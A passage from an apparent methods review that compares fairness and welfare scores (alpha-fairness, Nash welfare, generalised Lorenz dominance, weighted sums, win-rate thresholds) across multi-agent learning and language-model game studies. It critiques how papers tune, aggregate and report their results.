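The total, the geometric mean and the minimum belong to one family, which Jeonghoon Mo and Jean Walrand introduced in 2000 for sharing capacity on computer networks. *Alpha-fairness* adds up a transformed version of each payoff:

U = Σ Rᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σ log Rᵢ if α = 1

At α = 0 this score is the total payoff. At α = 1 it ranks policies as the geometric mean does, and as α grows without limit its ranking approaches that of the minimum payoff. A larger α gives more weight to gains by poorer agents. If one agent earns half as much as another, a small gain for the poorer agent counts 2^α times as much as the same gain for the richer one, or twice as much at α = 1 and four times as much at α = 2.

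In the example, B is best when α is below about 0.35, and C is best above that. Above about 0.55, B also ranks below A. Reporting these ranges is more informative than choosing one value of α, because readers can see how averse to inequality someone has to be to prefer C.

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* evaluates its methods at α = 0, at α = 1 and in the limit of large α. In Unfair Coins, where nearly all the coins belong to one agent, scores dropped sharply as α rose for agents trained on the group's average payoff or on their own, but barely changed for agents trained with FCGrad, the paper's own method. FCGrad scored highest in Cleanup at α = 1 and in the limit, and in Harvest at all three values.

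If one group scores higher than another at all three values of α, that is good evidence, but not a guarantee, that it also scores higher at the values between them. For example, payoffs of 200, 1.02 and 1.01 have a higher mean, geometric mean and minimum than payoffs of 10, 10 and 1. But at α = 2 the second group scores higher, because it has one poor agent instead of two.

The minimum is the most egalitarian member of the family and discards the most information. It ties A with C, although two agents earn more under C and none earns less. It also ranks B, with a total of 60, below a policy that gives every agent a payoff of 1. Breaking ties by the second-lowest payoff, then the third, and so on puts C ahead of A but leaves B last.

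### Weighted sums

Some researchers instead add the measures together, for example by scoring each outcome as the total plus w times the equality index. B is then best if w is below 32, C if it is between 32 and 100, and A if it is above 100. A large weight favours A over C, even though no agent is better off under A. The right weight also depends on the units, since multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies these limits by 10.

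Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, used a weighted sum to search for good rules of behaviour. Six language-model agents in two teams gathered materials for building projects, and every ten turns the simulation eliminated the agent that had contributed least. An automated search rewrote the agents' rules to raise the following score, with any negative result set to zero:

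0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

| Rules | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete and sabotage | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Found by the search | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The rules the search found are best or tied for best in every column, so they would come first under any positive weights. The order of the middle two is also fairly stable, since it would reverse only if conflict had more than twice the weight of productivity.

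The paper's headline figure, which puts the evolved rules 123 per cent above the rules to be helpful, harmless and honest, is less robust. The simulation always eliminates four of the six agents, so survival cannot exceed 33 per cent, and survival adds the same 0.1 to three of the four scores. Without that constant, the lead would be about 200 per cent. Kumar and colleagues include survival out of concern for the worst-off, but in these results it does not distinguish between the three groups whose agents avoided killing one another. The score also does not measure how the survivors shared the work or the materials.

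The floor at zero also hides differences. Without it, the sabotage rules would have scored about −0.07. With it, they get the same zero as a society many times more violent would. Kumar and colleagues justify the floor as a standard assumption of welfare economics, but a sum of utilities can normally be negative in that field.

### Comparisons that need no exchange rate

The economist Anthony Shorrocks showed in *Ranking Income Distributions* (1983) how to rank some pairs of policies without choosing among these scores. His method sorts each policy's payoffs from lowest to highest and adds them up one at a time.

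| Policy | Poorest agent | Poorest two | Poorest three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |

C's running totals are at least as high as A's in every column. Economists call this generalised Lorenz dominance. Shorrocks proved that when it holds, C does at least as well as A on every score that doesn't depend on which agent gets which payoff, rises with each agent's payoff and penalises inequality. These scores include total times equality, the geometric mean, the minimum and every other member of the alpha family.

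Yet A has the higher equality index, 1 against 0.9. The theorem does not apply to this index, because the index can fall when an agent gains. The ordinary Lorenz curve, from which the Gini coefficient derives, divides each running total by the final one, so it compares shares of the total and ignores how large the total is.

B's running totals start below those of the other two policies and end above them. When two policies' running totals cross like this, some acceptable scores favour one policy and some favour the other, so choosing between them requires a judgement about inequality. The test identifies these cases using only the sorted payoffs.

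A score that rises with both total welfare and equality can also rule out outcomes on the Pareto frontier. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a two-player game with two stable outcomes, one paying 15 and 10 and the other paying 1 and 11. Neither is better for both players. But the first gives more to the worse-off player (10 rather than 1) and has a higher total (25 rather than 12), so no score of this kind could favour the second.

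### Choosing training settings by two scores

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* contains the most thorough published comparison of these scores in trained agents. Its agents learn from their own experience to predict how rewarding a situation is, and use those predictions to judge how well others are doing. The paper compares them with agents that see the others' actual rewards. Each group includes benevolent agents, which value whatever the others gain, and agents that are averse to inequality.

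The researchers tuned each method on a few training runs, once to maximise total welfare and once to maximise Nash welfare. They then trained the methods again with the chosen settings in eight new runs. They computed the scores from each agent's average payoff over many episodes.

For most settings in Cleanup, the two scores rose together, since a group that produces almost nothing does badly on both. With five agents, they no longer did so above about 1,000 apples. The setting with the best total in tuning yielded 1,405 apples in the new runs, but its Nash welfare was 65 and the poorest agent got only 5 apples. The setting with the best Nash welfare yielded 1,353 apples, about 4 per cent fewer, with a Nash welfare of 270 and 252 apples for the poorest agent.

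The results for seven agents include the average payoff at each rank, which makes it possible to work out total times equality as well.

| Agents | Total | Total × equality | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, see actual rewards | 2,609 | 1,765 | 80 | 0 |
| Benevolent, predict rewards | 1,953 | 1,392 | 199 | 34 |
| Inequality-averse, predict rewards | 1,069 | 999 | 151 | 116 |

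Each group is best by at least one score. In the first group, five agents averaged between 401 and 568 apples and the other two earned nothing. Total times equality still ranks this group first by a wide margin, because each agent's weight depends only on its rank, and the poorest agents' weights are large but limited. The score is therefore unsuitable for anyone who thinks that no total can make up for an agent left with nothing.

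With three agents, most comparisons need no such judgement. Inequality-averse agents that saw actual rewards averaged 361, 243 and 216 apples. Their running totals were higher throughout than those of five of the six other methods, though some leads were too small to be reliable. The sixth method, the benevolent group that saw actual rewards, had a higher total but left one agent with nothing.

The paper's formula for Nash welfare adds 1 to each payoff before taking the geometric mean and subtracts 1 afterwards. Without this step, the first group in the table would score zero, but adding 1 makes the score depend on the units used for payoffs. If each apple were worth 0.01 instead of 1, the added 1 would equal the payoff from 100 apples, and the first group's score, calculated from average payoffs, would overtake the second's.

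In Escape Room, where an agent loses 1 by pulling the lever, the formula also adds 5 to each payoff. Groups of five with fixed roles earned the maximum total of 17 and had a Nash welfare of 6.96. When agents kept a record of who had been ahead, and those who had been ahead gave less weight to their own gains, the group shared the lever role. Their total fell to 13.08, but their Nash welfare rose to 7.50, and the poorest agent earned 1.27 instead of losing 1. If the formula had added 15 instead of 5, the groups with fixed roles would have had the higher Nash welfare.

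Harvest exposed further problems. The table gives results for seven agents, using the settings with the best totals in tuning.

| Agents | Total | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, see actual rewards | 657 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Benevolent, predictions guide learning updates | 416 | 35.9 | 8.5 |
| Control: own reward, rescaled | 302 | 42.0 | 31.2 |
| Own reward only | 211 | 30.1 | 27.9 |
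| Benevolent, predictions added to reward | −1,604 | 15.0 | −522 |

The control group had the highest Nash welfare, although its agents used no information about one another. The researchers correctly conclude that high welfare in this game is not evidence of a social preference. This is not a fault in the score, because the control group did collect more apples than ordinary selfish agents and left its poorest member slightly better off. Nash welfare measures how well the agents did, but explaining why they did well requires a comparison with such a control.

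The group in the last row lost 1,604 on average, yet its Nash welfare was almost three times that of the group that earned 657. This reveals a fault in the formula, which replaces negative payoffs with zero, so an agent that loses thousands counts the same as one that earns nothing. The uncertainty in this group's total is very large, which suggests that a few runs ended in mass punishment while the others went reasonably well. The losses in those few runs lower the average total but are almost entirely left out of the Nash score.

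Tuning by a score does not guarantee a better result on that score. For one method in Cleanup, the setting chosen for its Nash welfare later produced more apples than the setting chosen for its total (1,710 against 1,405) but slightly lower Nash welfare. With only three tuning runs per setting, chance can easily outweigh the difference between the criteria. The paper reports the total, Nash welfare and the lowest payoff side by side because "neither metric is enough alone".

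### Agents that pursue different scores

The choice of score can also affect how agents behave if designers build the score into them. Stastny and colleagues use a game in which two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player earns 4 and the second earns 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each earns 2. If they choose differently, neither earns anything.

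Each of three arrangements is best under a reasonable principle. Bach has the higher total payoff, 5 against 4, and Stravinsky has the higher minimum, 2 against 1. Nash welfare is highest when the players choose the concert by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, against 4 for either concert alone.

An earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, shows what can happen when designers choose their agents' scores separately. Some agents learned to maximise the total, and others a score that penalises inequality. When two separately trained agents both maximised the total, they averaged 3.87 and 0.97. When both used the score that penalises inequality, they earned 2 each. When they used different scores, both earned 0.00 on average over 40 training runs, because they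 kept going to different concerts, each the best choice under that agent's own score. These were simple agents from 2021, but the failure came from the conflict between their goals, so greater skill at pursuing the same goals would not remove it.

The later paper gives each agent a set of acceptable scores. If an agent finds that its partner is following a different score, it picks again from its own set. Pairs then failed to coordinate only when their sets had nothing in common. However, a partner that accepts only one score can exploit a flexible agent, since the pair always ends up using that score if the flexible agent accepts it too.

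Stastny and colleagues faced the same disagreement when measuring success. They rescaled each score so that failure to cooperate counted as 0 and the best achievable result as 1, then gave each pair of agents its highest rescaled score. This method is fair to agents that pursue any one of the principles, but it can penalise compromise. With the total and the minimum as the two scores, both concerts get 1. The coin toss gets only 0.9, because it reaches 90 per cent of the best total and 75 per cent of the best minimum.

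### Win rate as a threshold

None of these scores includes win rate. The requirements concern payoffs and do not determine how much payoff a victory is worth. Multiplying by the win rate does not solve the problem, because the ranking then depends on the strength of the opponent. In the example, A wins 60 per cent of its games, B 75 and C 90. Multiplying total times equality by these rates gives 24, 26.25 and 40.5, which puts B ahead of A. Against a weaker opponent, the win rates might be 95, 98 and 99 per cent. The scores would then be 38, 34.3 and 44.6, and A would be ahead of B again, although the agents' payoffs had not changed.

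A five-point gain in win rate also raises the product by a smaller percentage when the win rate is already high. Raising it from 45 to 50 per cent increases the score by 11 per cent, while raising it from 90 to 95 per cent increases the score by less than 6 per cent, even though the second change halves the number of defeats. If the payoffs already include a reward for winning, the score counts each victory twice.

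An alternative is to set a minimum win rate and compare payoffs only among the policies that reach it. A minimum of 70 per cent excludes A. The choice between B and C then depends on how payoffs are measured, because B has the higher total but C does better on the other combined scores. With a minimum of 80 per cent, only C remains.

Negotiation games for language models come close to this design. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, re-examined a benchmark in which six parties discuss five issues for 24 rounds. Each party has a private score of up to 100 for every possible deal and a minimum score it will accept. A final deal succeeds if it meets the minimums of both parties with a veto and at least three of the other four. In the basic game, 55 of the 720 possible deals pass this test, and 12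 meet the minimums of all six parties.

The re-analysis reported the sum, minimum and product of the parties' scores alongside the benchmark's success rate. The sum fell by 5.8 points per round for a weak model and rose by 0.9 for a strong one. The minimum and product largely followed the sum, which the researchers take as a sign that no party was dominating the others. However, measures that move together within one model's games could still rank two models differently.

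Success rates depend heavily on where the threshold is set. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, reached a successful deal in 17 of 20 basic games, but none of its deals gave all six parties the minimum they had been told to accept. If success had required meeting all six minimums, its success rate would have been zero instead of 85 per cent.

A threshold also suits Kumar and colleagues' simulation, in which a society fails unless both projects are complete and each team has a survivor. The weighted score does not include this condition, so two survivors from the same team count as much as one from each team. Checking for success before comparing scores would separate these cases.

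Thresholds also have drawbacks. A policy that wins 79 per cent of its games fails a threshold of 80 per cent however good its payoffs are, and one that wins 99 per cent gets no credit for the excess. With 100 test games, the margin of error near 80 per cent is about 8 percentage points, so chance will often determine whether a policy with a win rate near the threshold passes. A threshold is easiest to defend when it comes from the task, such as the share of patients a team must save, and when the researcher sets it before seeing any results.

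## How papers choose what to report

Papers that study the same games often report different measures. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports only total welfare for Commons Harvest and Clean Up. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) also reports equality for similar versions of the two games. *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (Dong, Li and colleagues) reports the agents' total payoff and the standard deviation of their payoffs divided by the mean. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) instead measures how rewards and behaviour depend on an agent's place in a network. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores language models on their stated reasoning and messages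 as well as their results.

The table compares these five papers with nine others. All 14 come from a hand-picked reading list rather than a systematic search, and they include almost no StarCraft papers. The four from before 2025 are there for historical context. The last column shows whether all of a paper's measures rank the same method, model or condition first.

| Paper | Games | Measures | Reason or aim | Runs | Same winner? |
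|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKee and colleagues, 2020 | Cleanup, HarvestPatch | Total, equality | Study mixed social preferences | 4 per setting | No in HarvestPatch |
| *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, 2022 | Cleanup, Harvest | Total, equality, labour, equality of labour | One number can hide inequality | 10 in Cleanup, one seed in Harvest | Yes in Cleanup, no in Harvest |
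| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Public goods game, Cleanup, Harvest, StarCraft | Total and equality; win rate in StarCraft | Align individual and group interests | 50 in public goods game, 3 elsewhere | Yes in public goods game |
| Piatti and colleagues, 2024 | Fishery, pasture, river | Survival, gain, equality, overuse | Test whether groups sustain a resource | 5 | Yes on average, no in fishery |
| Dong and colleagues, 2025 | Job scheduling, Cleanup, Harvest and others | Total, relative spread of payoffs | Balance self-interest, group interest and fairness | Not in main text | No in job scheduling |
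| Kim and Sycara, 2025 | Unfair Coins, Cleanup, Harvest | Average payoff, Gini, Jain's index, alpha-fairness | Raise payoffs and equalise them | 4 | No in Harvest |
| Willis and colleagues, 2025 | Commons Harvest, Clean Up, Externality Mushrooms | Total | Common in the literature | 5 | Only one measure |
| Altmann and colleagues, 2026 | Prisoner's Dilemma, coin games, Harvest | Cooperative behaviour; total, equality and peace in an appendix | Rewards change during training | 20 | Probably not in Harvest |
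| Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026 | Fishery | Survival, catch, equality | Test a learning rule for symmetric games | 5 | Yes |
| Gao and Ventresca, 2026 | Cleanup, Harvest | Reward by network position, punishing, cleaning | Explain behaviour | 5 | No methods ranked |
| Oin and colleagues, 2026 | Shared pools on a network | Cooperation, average resources, Gini | Balance incentives, sustainability and fairness | 50 test runs | No |
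| *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, 2026 | Cleanup, Harvest, Escape Room | Total, Nash welfare, minimum | No measure is enough alone | 8 | No |
| Xie and colleagues, 2026 | 24 games | Behaviour, reasoning, communication | Outcomes can hide intentions | 50 episodes per pairing | No |
| Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026 | Cleanup, Liar's Bar | Scores, equality | Study secret cheating tools | 3 series | No in Liar's Bar |

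In nine of the papers, the winner of at least one comparison depends on the measure used, and this is probably true of a tenth paper. The papers were hand-picked, so they can't show how common this is in the field. Nine of the papers relied on five runs or fewer for at least one game, so chance may explain some of the disagreements between measures.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2022) reports that, in Harvest, agents trained with its own method collected 47 per cent more than agents trained only on their own rewards, but the selfish agents scored higher on equality, 0.99 against 0.96. All four methods scored at least 0.88 on equality, and the paper concludes that equality may be easy to achieve in Harvest. A small lead on a measure that every method does well on is a poor reason to prefer the selfish agents.

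### The game, the training goal and the meaning of cooperation

The game seems to influence which measures authors report. Li and colleagues reported total welfare and equality for three games but win rate for StarCraft, although every StarCraft unit had its own reward. Convention probably explains much of the change in measure, since the authors and the method were the same throughout. Another possible reason is that a battle has an obvious winner, while an apple harvest does not.

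Gao and Ventresca departed from the custom for Cleanup and Harvest by using the Bridging Capacity Index as their main measure for the group. They placed agents in a network and added the rewards of certain neighbours to each agent's own. The index averages scores for the agents' positions in the network, weighted by what each agent earned. A position scores high if it connects agents that have no link to each other. In a star of five agents, where the outer four link only to the hub, the hub scores 0.75 and the others score 0, so the index is 0.75 times the hub's share of the rewards. When agents cared about all their direct neighbours, the median index in Harvest was 0.023, so the hub received only about 3 per cent of the rewards.

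This measure suits the study's purpose, which is to explain behaviour rather than resolve the dilemmas, but it can't replace a measure of equality. If every agent is linked to every other, all five positions score 0.234, so the index is 0.234 even if one agent takes every apple.

Authors also tend to measure what they trained their agents to do, and Dong and colleagues are the clearest example. Their method balances each agent's own payoff, the group's average payoff, and fairness, and they report a measure for each. In training, the fairness goal penalises the squared gap between each agent's reward and the group average at every step. Averaged over the agents, this penalty is the variance of their rewards. The published fairness measure is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, divided by the mean. (Readers can convert this ratio to Jain's index, which equals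 1/(1 + ratio²). A ratio of 0.5, for example, gives 0.8.)

A method has an obvious advantage on a measure close to its own goal, but the new methods did not win on both measures in every game. In the job-scheduling game, one of them tied for the highest total with agents trained only on their own reward. Agents trained on the average reward, and agents trained with an older fairness method called SOTO, had more equal payoffs. The authors suggest that their methods could not restrain greedy agents effectively because the game has only one resource.

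The best counterexample comes from Oin and colleagues, who trained a planner to maximise the population's average resources and also reported the share of individuals who cooperated and the Gini coefficient. Good results on these two measures are more impressive than a high average, because training did not directly reward them. But the fairly low inequality may not be entirely a by-product of raising resources, because early in training the planner imitated hand-written rules, one of which shared everything equally.

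What authors mean by cooperation also affects what they report. Willis and colleagues define it through total welfare. An agent cooperates if its policy gives the group a higher total than defecting would, and a group cooperates fully if it earns as much as agents trained to maximize the group's total. This definition doesn't include equality. In a recording of Clean Up from before the agents shared rewards, three of them clean at the start and then leave to harvest. After training with shared rewards, one of the three cleaned full-time and harvested nothing, though it received part of what the others earned.

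In their results for Commons Harvest, one agent alone on the map collected more than the best group of seven. The authors point out that seven agents who fully shared their rewards would all be better off if one harvested and the other six stayed in an empty corner. Judged by total welfare, that group would be cooperating better than one in which all seven harvested. Someone who thinks cooperation requires joint effort would disagree, and would need a measure of who did the work.

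Kong and colleagues had a broader aim in 2024, "to promote group collaboration without compromising fairness", so they reported equality. But authors do not always base their main results on the measure that matches their definition. Altmann and colleagues introduce total welfare as their measure of cooperation, but they leave it to an appendix and use measures of behaviour for their main results. They were right not to rely on equality alone, because the appendix shows that, for two rival methods, equality hardly changed under two of the four alterations while other measures shifted significantly.

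These explanations are hard to separate, because researchers who think of cooperation as high total welfare will often train agents to produce it. The evidence is clearest for the influence of the game, because two groups changed their main measure from game to game while testing the same method. Li and colleagues switched to win rate for StarCraft, and Altmann and colleagues used a different measure of behaviour for each type of game.

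### Decisions that can change the winner

Even after researchers choose their measures, their other decisions can favour one method, especially how they tune the training settings. In 2020, McKee and colleagues gave each agent a preferred balance between its own reward and the average reward of the others. They tuned the strength of this preference to get the highest total reward in groups of purely altruistic agents, then used the same strength for every population, including those that mixed different preferences.

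| Population | HarvestPatch total | Cleanup total |
|---|---|---|
| All altruistic | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, mostly altruistic | 1,168 | 1,939 |
| All selfish | 588 | −10 |

This choice gave the altruistic populations an advantage, since the setting suited them and might not have suited the others. The mixed populations' large lead in Cleanup is therefore more convincing than the altruistic populations' lead in HarvestPatch. The authors were surprised that altruistic populations had lower equality than most others, with rewards concentrated among a few agents. Tuning for the total may have contributed to this. The tuning results marked the populations in which some agents earned nothing or lost reward, but this information was not used to choose the setting.

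Willis and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning on single-player versions of their games, where the agent's payoff is also the total payoff. However, the best settings for a lone agent may not be the best for a group.

A statistical threshold can also affect the conclusion. The same researchers let each agent keep a share *s* of its rewards and divide the rest equally among the others. To find the largest share agents could keep and still cooperate, they looked for the largest *s* at which the average total was not significantly below the best. The table gives the average totals over five runs and the p-values for comparing them with the best.

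| Share kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 (p = 0.01) | 3,646 (p = 0.00) |
| 0.29 | 540 (best) | 4,173 (p = 0.06) |
| 0.25 | 510 (p = 0.17) | 4,613 (best) |
| 0.22 | 524 (p = 0.27) | 4,289 (p = 0.20) |

The researchers counted a total as worse if p was below 0.1, which gave 0.29 for Commons Harvest and 0.25 for Clean Up. Cooperation therefore seems harder to achieve in Clean Up. With the more common threshold of 0.05, Clean Up would also get 0.29, and the two games would look equally difficult.

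The same figures show how averaging over games of different scale can mislead. Totals in Clean Up are more than eight times as high as in Commons Harvest, so Clean Up would dominate a combined score. Adding the two totals puts a share of 0.22 ahead of 0.29, by 4,813 to 4,713. Converting each total to a percentage of the best in its game before averaging puts 0.29 ahead, by 95.2 to 95.0. Differences this small are well within the noise, and the authors sensibly analyse each game separately.

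Averaging payoffs over runs before computing equality can hide the inequality within each run, as it would have in Li and colleagues' public goods game. Averages of behaviour can also mislead. Gao and Ventresca measure an agent's role in Cleanup by dividing its cleaning actions by the sum of its cleaning actions and the apples it harvests, so a pure cleaner scores 1 and a pure harvester 0. The average in one set of experiments on the star network was 0.668, which could mean that about two thirds of the agents only cleaned or that every agent did both jobs. Gao and Ventresca explain that agents took up cleaning at random from run to run, which the average alone would not have shown.

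Excluding runs can raise a method's average without improving the method. Jaques and colleagues' 2018 decision to omit runs with an idle agent could have had this effect. Oin and colleagues handled failed runs better, by keeping them in the average. When they checked their training procedure, they counted a run as successful if more than 90 per cent of individuals cooperated. Seven of eight runs succeeded, and the published average across all eight was 94.4 per cent. The standard deviation was 3.8 points, so even the failed run must have ended with at least 84 per cent cooperating. Leaving it out could have raised the average only to about 96 per cent.

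### Tests of what language models do, think and say

Xie and colleagues built M3-Bench because outcomes alone can give a false impression of an agent's intentions. An agent that cooperates only until it can exploit its partner has the same early record as one that intends to keep cooperating.

The benchmark has 24 games in four levels: single encounters between two players, repeated encounters, group dilemmas, and games with hidden information, such as Kuhn poker, a very simple form of poker. The 11 models tested were released between August and December 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them. They played with and without messages, for 50 episodes per pairing and condition. Fifty people played all 24 games.

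Each player receives three scores out of 100. The behaviour score combines statistics such as payoffs, wins and cooperation rates, depending on the game. For the reasoning score, Claude Opus 4.5 grades the reasons players give for their decisions. For the communication score, a language model sorts their messages into 15 types, and the benchmark also checks whether players did what they said they would. The table gives some averages for the fourth level.

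| Player | Behaviour | Reasoning | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

The main finding is that models built for extended reasoning, such as GPT-5 pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale, reasoned best but communicated poorly. Their behaviour scores remained competitive, so measuring outcomes alone would not have revealed their poor communication.

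Which model ranks first depends on which scores are included. With equal weights for the three scores and the four levels, GPT-5.1 comes first with 88.3, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 88.1. Without the communication score, GPT-5 pro comes first, and without the reasoning score, Claude Opus 4.5 does. The paper reports that its main conclusions hold under other weights, but those conclusions concern patterns such as the gap between reasoning and communication, not which model is best. It also recommends comparing the three scores instead of merging them.

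The paper's conclusion that people were markedly more consistent than the models across the three scores, especially at the fourth level, is less secure because it depends on the paper's own consistency statistic. The main scores do not show a clear human advantage over every model. Across the three games with separate results at the fourth level, the average difference between the highest and lowest score is 7.3 points for both people and Claude, and 7.0 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model. People were more consistent than Claude in Kuhn poker, where their scores lie within 4 points of one another and Claude's differ by up to 7.

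Another concern is that Claude was both a judge and a contestant. It did not rate its own reasoning highest, and the authors found that their results held up when they changed the judge. They also accept that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached a decision. A mismatch between a model's stated plan and its action is still worth knowing about, whatever the cause.

Measures of behaviour need interpretation too. Gao and Ventresca counted how often agents in Harvest fined others, but a count alone would make an agent look aggressive whether it fined others to protect apples for agents it cared about or to get apples for itself. In most of their five-agent networks, at least one of the best-connected agents fined others often to protect apples for the agents it cared about, and earned little itself. In the star network, the hub failed to learn this in three of five runs. The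 outer agents then fined one another to get apples for themselves, and the group's total was lower than in any other network.

M3-Bench merges payoffs and wins into one behaviour score, so a reader cannot tell from that score whether a model won more often or earned more. The 2026 re-analysis of negotiation games discussed earlier reported success and the parties' scores separately. That format is more useful for comparing measures, and a benchmark could also add reasoning and communication scores to it.

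### Data that would let readers rank the methods again

Many of these decisions would matter less if authors also published the results behind their averages. A single file would be enough, with a row for each agent in each test episode listing the method, the training run, the agent's role and its payoff in the game's original rewards. If agents can give rewards away, another column could show the payoff after gifts. Readers could then calculate the total, any index of equality, Nash welfare or the minimum payoff, either before or after averaging over runs.

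The file should also record how each episode ended, for example in a win, a draw, a timeout or the collapse of the resource. Readers could then apply their own rule for whether a draw counts as a success or how long a fishery has to last. Failed runs belong in the file even if the authors exclude them from their averages. Readers can't tell from the payoffs which measure the authors used for tuning, so the paper has to state it.

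Willis and colleagues used 225 episodes to test each combination of cooperative and selfish policies. If each of five training runs used that many episodes with seven agents, each setting would produce 7,875 payoffs, which would fit in a small file.

Authors also need to give their exact formulas, including details that look purely technical. Oin and colleagues add a small constant to the average in the denominator of the Gini coefficient. If nobody has any resources, the usual formula gives zero divided by zero, but with the constant it gives 0, which means perfect equality. After cooperation collapsed under equal sharing, the Gini coefficient approached 0 on three of the four types of network they tested, but was close to 1 on the fourth, where a few individuals still had resources.
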